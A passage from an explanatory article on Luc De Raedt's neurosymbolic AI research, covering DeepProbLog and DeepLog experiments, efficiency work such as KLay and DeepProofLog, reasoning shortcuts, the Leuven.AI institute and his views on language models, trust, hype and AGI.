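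Manhaeve and colleagues also put the trained network, without further training, into a program for adding two-digit numbers, which got 93.36 per cent of the sums right. An ordinary network trained on 15,000 two-digit examples got 60.85 per cent right.

Another experiment showed how probability helps when some labels are wrong. The researchers replaced some of the correct sums with random numbers and changed the program to allow for each label being wrong with some unknown probability. When 80 per cent of the labels were random, this version still reached 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 46 per cent for DeepProbLog without the change and 9 per cent for the ordinary network. It also estimated the share of random labels at 80.3 per cent. The definition of learning in early inductive logic programming did not allow for such errors, whereas a DeepProbLog programmer can describe them in the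 program.

DeepProbLog can also fill gaps in a program. In one test, the researchers supplied a standard sorting method without the step that decides whether to swap two numbers, and a neural network learned that step from examples of sorted lists. After training on lists of two to six numbers, the program sorted lists of 64 without error. An earlier system, differentiable Forth, failed once the training lists had four numbers. Filling gaps in this way is a modest kind of program synthesis, because a person has already written most of the program.

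### DeepLog, the second grant

By the early 2020s, many research groups had built systems that combined logic with neural networks, each with its own language and software. De Raedt calls them an "alphabet soup". His second ERC Advanced Grant, from the 2023 call, funds his search for what they have in common. KU Leuven (2024) announced the grant in April 2024 and noted that such grants are usually worth up to 2.5 million euros. The project, Deep Probabilistic Logics (DeepLog), started on 1 November 2024, according to researchportal.be.

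In his proposal, which CORDIS reproduces, De Raedt sums up his approach as "NeuroSymbolic AI = Neural + Probabilistic + Logical AI". Most definitions of neurosymbolic AI don't require probability, but De Raedt includes it because he regards logic and probability as the two main ways to reason, and neural networks as the way to learn. He promised a general framework with open-source software, and said it would not be "yet another NeSy system".

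The theoretical part came in July 2025. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, propose that nearly all these systems calculate the same kind of quantity:

F(φ) = ∫ l(φ, ω) b(φ, ω) dm(ω)

Here φ is a logical formula and ω is a possible world. The logic function l selects the worlds that satisfy the formula, and the belief function b gives each world a weight, often using a neural network. The integral adds up the results, and m determines how much each part of the space of worlds counts. When the number of worlds is finite, the integral is an ordinary sum. In the path example, l is 1 in the five worlds with a path and 0 in the other three, b is each world's probability, and F is 0.58.

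De Smet and De Raedt fit 26 existing systems into this definition. Some of these use fuzzy logic, in which statements are true to a degree. In their example, happiness requires coffee or a publication. If each of these has the value 0.5, and the values are independent probabilities, "coffee or publication" has probability 0.75. In one common fuzzy logic, the two values add up to 1, so the statement is completely true. The definition covers both approaches. It is broader than De Raedt's slogan because a system can satisfy it without using probability.

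Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025), in *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, turned the definition into a working system. Researchers can change one ingredient, such as the kind of logic, and keep everything else the same. One of their experiments compared two ways of using a rule. A system can apply the rule each time it answers, as DeepProbLog does, or use it only during training, as a penalty for answers that break it. On the addition of longer numbers, the accuracy in per cent was:

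| Digits in each number | Rule applied to every answer | Rule as a training penalty | Neural network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.90 | 97.26 | 97.46 |
| 2 | 95.64 | 83.66 | 79.36 |
| 3 | 94.21 | 1.86 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 91.76 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

With single digits, the advantage DeepProbLog had in 2019 has almost disappeared, because the neural network used for comparison is now better. With three digits, the network alone fails almost completely. A system that applies the rule still only has to recognise digits, and it loses accuracy only because a longer sum gives it more chances to misread one. Derkinderen and colleagues present these tests as a demonstration of their software and caution against treating the results as final.

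Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues released the software in May 2026 as an extension of PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks (*DeepLog*, 2026). A programmer can add a logical rule to an existing model as one more component, without rebuilding the model around a special language. This is the open-source software De Raedt promised, but other research groups will have to adopt it before it can bring order to the alphabet soup.

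Most of the grant's other publications so far are also about methods, judging by the list in CORDIS's *Deep Probabilistic Logics*. A few are about applications, including a 2025 paper on reading handwritten tax forms and a 2026 paper on modelling and reducing bias with ProbLog.

### The cost of exact answers

The most common objection to these systems is that they are slow. Finding the exact probability of a query is a type of counting problem that no known method solves quickly in every case. In DeepProbLog, each example from a simplified poker game took an average of 1.3 seconds to prepare and compile, then 0.05 seconds to evaluate. Manhaeve and colleagues saved time by storing circuits and reusing them. The single-digit addition task needs only 19 circuits, one for each possible sum, however many images there are.

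Evaluating the circuits was also slow. Neural networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast when they can do many similar calculations at once, but a circuit is an irregular web of additions and multiplications. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) showed that circuits can run efficiently on GPUs, contrary to what earlier researchers had concluded. KLay sorts the operations into layers, each of which needs only the results of the one before, so the GPU can calculate a whole layer at once. For single-digit addition, one pass through the training data took 242 seconds in DeepProbLog and 1.26 seconds with KLay. De Raedt was not an author, but his grant helped fund the work and he gave feedback on it.

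DeepLog uses KLay. Derkinderen and colleagues measured the average time for one addition query, in milliseconds:

| Digits in each number | DeepProbLog (ordinary processor) | DeepLog (ordinary processor) | DeepLog (GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.14 | 0.0109 | 0.00056 |
| 2 | 35.2 | 0.0413 | 0.00152 |
| 3 | 132 | 2.43 | 0.152 |
| 4 | no result | 196 | 54.0 |

On a GPU, DeepLog is about 11,000 times as fast as DeepProbLog for single digits and about 870 times as fast for three digits. Part of the gain comes from handling many queries together, which the original DeepProbLog didn't do. The times also leave out compilation, which KLay does not speed up. In the last two rows, a fourth digit makes a query on the GPU about 355 times slower, so faster hardware makes larger problems feasible but doesn't stop the steep growth in running time.

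Another approach is to calculate something easier. *DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025), which De Raedt co-authored, replaces possible worlds with probabilities for the steps of a proof. At each step, a neural network gives each possible next step a probability, based on what remains to be proved. The probability of a query is then the chance that a prover choosing steps this way will succeed. In the network with three edges, this would be the chance that the prover finds a path from a to c, not the chance that a path exists. That is good enough for some purposes, but a biologist who wants to know whether a gene and a disease are connected needs the probability that a path exists.

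The change makes much longer sums possible. DeepProofLog learned to add 100-digit numbers in 106 minutes, while all six rival systems exceeded the 24-hour limit. It got 37.8 per cent of the sums right, though a correct sum normally requires reading 200 images without a mistake. Addition is unusually convenient because a program can work through it column by column and remember only what it carries. Derkinderen and colleagues point out that such a simplification is not possible in general. When Jiao and colleagues used an approximate version of their method, meant for problems without a convenient structure, it got none of the 100-digit sums right.

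They also tested the approximate version on filling in missing facts in large databases of relations. On a family database, it needed 12,334 evaluations, whereas a rival method had to generate 181,095 instances of the rules to search three steps deep. On a harder database of word meanings, it scored 0.834 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.833 for the purely neural model it built on. The logic added almost nothing to the accuracy there, but it did supply a readable proof for each answer.

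### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Another objection is that the neural network can learn the wrong meanings for images and still satisfy the rules, because its only feedback is whether the final answer fits. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

Ordinary digit addition mostly prevents it. If the network reads every 4 as a 7, two images of 4 give 14, and the correct sum of 8 exposes the error. But this depends on the training examples. If 3s and 5s appeared only in pairs of one 3 and one 5, the network could swap the two and every sum would still be right.

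Manhaeve and colleagues ran into the problem in their 2019 paper. In one task, the sum was also an image, so the program had three images and only the rule that the first two add up to the third. The network soon learned to read every image as 0, which never broke the rule because 0 + 0 = 0. The researchers then penalized the network for giving the same answer to everything. A weak penalty made no difference, a medium one worked in some runs, and a strong one consistently led to the right digits. The penalty assumes that the images are varied, so it could mislead a network if most of them were zeros.

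In another task, each picture showed two coins and was labelled only by whether they showed the same side. A network that swaps heads and tails still gets every label right. Of 100 training runs, 56 found no solution, 33 found one with unintended meanings, and only 11 found the intended one. When one of the coins was labelled in ten extra pictures, 92 per cent of runs reached the intended solution, and with twenty such pictures, 96 per cent did. Extra information helped less in the poker game. A tenth of the examples revealed a hidden card, but four runs out of ten still failed, in some cases because the network had confused queens with aces.

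The DeepLog experiments contain a similar ambiguity. One task was to judge from images whether a small Sudoku grid was valid, and the version that applied the rules to every answer scored 99.7 per cent on average precision. Sudoku only requires the symbols in each row, column and box to differ. As Derkinderen and colleagues note, the network can learn any matching of symbols to images, so a high score does not show that it can tell which digit is which. This would matter to someone who reads the program's proof as an explanation, because the proof could name the wrong digits even when the program judges the grid correctly.

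## Leuven.AI and his public statements on AI

Leuven.AI began in 2018 as an attempt to connect AI researchers scattered across KU Leuven's faculties and give outsiders a single point of contact. The university recognised it as the KU Leuven Institute for Artificial Intelligence in January 2020, according to *Leuven.AI* (2025), its entry in the OECD's directory of AI policies. Institutes with this status do interdisciplinary research on socially relevant themes that should remain important in the long term, as India Education Diary's *KU Leuven Launches Three New Institutes to Drive Research and Innovation* explains.

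The official launch took place on 2 March, probably in 2020, two months after the recognition, though 2021 is possible. The date comes from an undated article by Media and Learning, a European site about media in education, which gives the year only as "this year".

researchportal.be's *The KU Leuven Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Leuven.AI)* lists four aims for the institute: to unite the university's AI experts in one interdisciplinary centre, to give them a forum for starting joint research, to contribute to teaching, and to offer expertise on AI, including its limitations and its ethical, legal and social implications. At first, the institute's main scientific goal was to find and develop showcase applications of AI within the university.

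According to the OECD entry, Leuven.AI involves more than 100 professors, hundreds of researchers and 500 master's students, who work on more than 15 topics. Most of these people belong to other departments. The institute's own core team consists of a manager and an administrator.

De Raedt shares the leadership with four co-directors, according to the institute's *Members* page. Tinne Tuytelaars is responsible for research policy, Tinne De Laet for education, Bart De Moor for relations with policymakers, and Roger Vergauwen for PhELSI, a group that deals with philosophical, ethical, legal and social questions. Seven of the group's 12 listed members are legal scholars and three are philosophers. The executive committee also includes Johan Suykens, for the advanced master's programme in AI, and Jan De Bruyne, from the law faculty. A steering committee of 11 professors leads the work in four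 areas: machine learning and data science; language, speech and vision; reasoning, acting and decision-making; and applications. The page still listed De Raedt as director on 27 July 2026, the latest confirmation of his post.

On 25 September 2023, KU Leuven signed a memorandum of understanding with TU Eindhoven and RWTH Aachen, two technical universities with their own AI institutes. The partners planned joint funding applications, joint doctoral and postdoctoral programmes, regular exchanges of researchers and students, and events such as workshops and hackathons, according to India Education Diary's *KU Leuven, TU Eindhoven, and RWTH Aachen Unite to Pool Expertise* (2023). Luc Sels, then KU Leuven's rector, said the three had complementary expertise and were near enough to each other to work together easily. The memorandum is a statement of intent and does not show how much of the plan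 the partners have carried out.

### Learning without reasoning

De Raedt's main criticism of current AI predates ChatGPT and appears in a description of his 2020 Francqui course that the University of Antwerp published. According to the description, AI had started with reasoning but now focused almost exclusively on learning. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had reached unprecedented accuracy on many prediction tasks. But it was not "a universal solution", because it needed vast amounts of data, produced models that nobody could explain, offered no guarantees, and was very sensitive to the type of training data.

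He later made a similar criticism of language models when KU Leuven (2024) announced his second ERC grant, saying that they have "no notion of logic or probability" and are therefore "not reliable for all tasks". He said ChatGPT could write coherent sentences but lacked the formal knowledge of mathematics, physics or chemistry to handle certain problems correctly.

His remark about probability presumably refers to the probabilities of facts. Taken literally, it is wrong, because a language model works by giving each possible next word a probability. ProbLog's probabilities for a statement and its negation always add up to 1, while a language model's may not if it estimates the two separately.

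*Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter by Meert, De Laet and De Raedt in a 2025 Cambridge handbook, uses route directions to illustrate the problem. Asked for a route between two addresses, ChatGPT may confidently include a turn between two streets that don't connect. It can also get routes right, because its training data include guidebooks by people who knew the way. But if the situation has changed, or nobody has described the route before, patterns in language may not be enough. A system that can reason would work out the new route from its knowledge of which streets connect. The example is dated, since the chapter refers to the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, as "upcoming".

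De Raedt's solution is to give the system the knowledge that people already have. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, the abstract of a 2026 keynote, he writes that "one should not learn what one already knows". The handbook chapter gives the example of a country's tax rules, which are already written down. A programmer can encode them directly, so it makes little sense for a machine to learn them from tax declarations. This argument is strong for tax law, but much weaker for things that people know and can't put into rules, such as what a pedestrian looks like. De Raedt leaves those to neural networks.

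### A test for reasoning

Whether language models can reason depends partly on what counts as reasoning. De Raedt and his co-authors use a definition by the machine learning researcher Léon Bottou, who defines reasoning as manipulating "previously acquired knowledge in order to answer a new question". The definition covers both logic and probability. It also suggests testing a model by giving it some knowledge and a question whose answer it can't have memorised.

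Meert and colleagues give a small example in which three friends choose a restaurant:

- Ann wants Asian or Indian food, and it has to be vegan.
- Bob wants Italian or Asian food, but if it is vegan, he wants Indian.
- Carry wants vegan or Indian food, and does not want Italian.
- Indian food counts as Asian.

Ann's condition makes the food vegan. Bob's then makes it Indian, and the last line makes it Asian as well. Carry rules out Italian. All the conditions now hold, so the friends should look for a vegan Indian restaurant.

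This is a satisfiability (SAT) problem, where the task is to determine whether some combination of yes-or-no choices meets every condition. The four choices here give 16 combinations, but each further choice doubles the number, and no known method is fast in every case. Many problems in planning, scheduling and logic can be rewritten as SAT problems. In 3-SAT, each condition lists three options, at least one of which must hold.

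*Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024), which De Raedt co-wrote, proposes 3-SAT as a test for language models. It gives several reasons to doubt that good answers alone show reasoning. Models can pick up statistical hints in the questions, much as the horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by watching its questioner. The explanations they write can misrepresent how they reached an answer. A theoretical result also shows that a single layer of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can't reliably combine two relations over a large set of objects, such as combining "father" and "parent" to get "grandfather".

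3-SAT is useful because researchers can control how hard the problems are. Almost any combination works if there are few conditions, while a contradiction soon appears if there are very many. The hardest problems lie in between, where a solver may get a long way before an early choice turns out to be wrong. The researchers looked at how performance changes between the easy and hard regions, because an average score could hide a model that succeeds only on easy problems. A drop in the hard region needs careful interpretation, though, since ordinary SAT solvers also need many more steps there. De Raedt and his co-authors returned to the subject in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025).

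### Proofs, constraints and trust

De Raedt told WASP in 2023 that combining learning and reasoning is "central to trustworthy AI", because a system that cannot reason cannot justify its results. He had already described logical models as understandable and interpretable, "unlike deep networks", in *Logic and Learning* (2018), TU Delft's announcement of a guest lecture.

His most detailed comments on the subject come from his interview with Demers during the IJCAI conference in Montreal in August 2025. If a system proves something, he said, "the proof is, in a sense, the explanation". This gives a proof an advantage over a language model's written reasons, because the proof is how the system actually reached its answer.

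De Raedt claims less when a neural network supplies some of the facts, because the proof is then only part of the explanation and doesn't let him "look deep inside the neural network". The system can still report its most likely proof. In the earlier example of adding two handwritten digits, this proof shows that the answer was 8 mainly because the network classified the images as a 3 and a 5, but not why it classified the first image as a 3.

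Meert and colleagues argue that such an explanation is often enough. A driver who stops at a red light can say that the light was red, without describing how the eye and brain turn light into objects. That is reasonable as long as the driver saw correctly. But the same chapter describes adversarial examples, in which someone changes a few pixels so that a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, though a person would notice no difference. A car with perfect traffic rules could then produce a valid proof that it should keep driving. An investigator would need to know why the car misread the sign, which the proof would not show. Reasoning shortcuts, in which a network learns the wrong meanings for its symbols, cause the same problem without an attacker.

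De Raedt also sees constraints as a source of trust. If developers build rules into the learning process, he told Demers, they know that the system will obey them, which "already gives you some trust", even though it is not a full explanation. Whether the system does obey them depends on how developers apply the rules. It can still break a rule that only adds a penalty during training, as happened in the DeepLog experiments with longer sums. A rule applied to every answer does provide a guarantee, but only in terms of what the network has recognised, so a car that must never drive on the pavement could still do so if it fails to recognise the pavement.

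The handbook chapter gives three reasons why high accuracy is not enough for trust. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time may still make most of its mistakes on one group, as happened with facial recognition systems whose training data included too few people of colour. A medical model trained only on adults may be wrong about children. And a model may break legal or ethical requirements, such as the ban on driving on the pavement. Constraints mainly help with this last problem, while for the other two, developers need to know who is missing from the data. Meert and colleagues add that an exact proof that a finished model meets a requirement is often too hard to produce, which is an argument for building the requirement in from the start.

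Some of De Raedt's supporters claim more for neurosymbolic AI than he does. In its report on his IJCAI keynote, WASP (2025) wrote that it promises "explainable, trustworthy, and safe systems". In the interview, De Raedt spoke of partial explanations and "some trust". He served on the programme committee of an invitation-only workshop on neurosymbolic AI in Sweden in March 2026, whose planned topics included safety and mathematical guarantees.

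### Hype and public debate

In his keynote, De Raedt predicted that neurosymbolic AI would reach the top of its "hype curve" within two to five years. He was pleased that the field was growing, but told Demers that people might see neurosymbolic AI as a universal solution and then be disappointed, because a model has to suit its task. The term's many meanings add to the risk. He prefers a narrow definition, which he considers the most challenging.

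He gave the same warning about deep learning in 2020. He has also helped raise expectations himself by calling his Antwerp course "The next wave of AI". But when Demers asked whether neurosymbolic AI might lose both the efficiency of neural networks and the rigour of logic, he agreed that this was a risk. He said that the full combination requires a lot of computation, so researchers should build specialised systems for particular tasks. He also pointed out that neural networks became popular only after years of engineering work on hardware and software tools. According to the handbook chapter, researchers do not yet understand how to integrate learning and reasoning fully.

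De Raedt has also written about AI in Dutch, including a 2020 essay titled *Over machines die leren* ("On machines that learn"). A search of the Dutch-language press found no statement by him on AI regulation, existential risk or the open letters about AI, but it covered little of the Flemish press, where he may have commented on these topics. The handbook chapter mentions the EU's data protection law and the AI Act only as reasons for the growing interest in trustworthy AI, and does not evaluate either law.

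### Language models and proof checkers

At the end of the 2025 interview, De Raedt said he would like to see language models used to build reliable proof systems, with "real logical reasoning with guarantees", which would give people the power of both. He added that this was "not happening yet".

A proof checker does a simpler job than the Prolog program that searched for Tom's grandfather. It tests whether each step of a finished proof follows from the rules. Suppose someone claims that Karel is Tom's grandfather because Karel is Jan's father and Jan is Tom's parent. The checker finds no support for the second statement, so it rejects the proof. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. A model can therefore make many mistakes, which waste time but don't make an accepted proof less reliable.

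This arrangement fits the wish that De Raedt expressed. The language model supplies the ideas, and the checker supplies the guarantee.

But in the same answer, he asked for "deep interfaces" between the two approaches, which a language model with a separate checker doesn't clearly provide. He wants a combined system to contain both ordinary neural networks and ordinary logic as special cases. A model and a checker meet this requirement trivially, because they are two programs and either can run without the other. In DeepProbLog, by contrast, the network learns from the logic program's calculations. Developers can connect a language model and a checker more closely by rewarding the model in training when the checker accepts its proofs, but the model still learns only whether a proof passed, and there are no probabilities for uncertain facts.

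The argument for a deeper combination has to rest mainly on tasks outside mathematics. For pure mathematics, a language model with a separate checker may be enough, because mathematicians can state a theorem exactly and people can confirm that the computer has checked the right statement. But a warehouse robot has to decide whether another truck is still behind a column, and no checker can establish that from an unclear camera image. De Raedt's approach is aimed at problems like this, where the facts are uncertain.

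### Artificial general intelligence

Demers also reports that De Raedt did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive "in the next few years". Some of his students disagreed, and he said he enjoyed the debates in his lab. Her article does not give his definition of AGI or his reasons. If "the next few years" means three, his prediction runs until August 2028.
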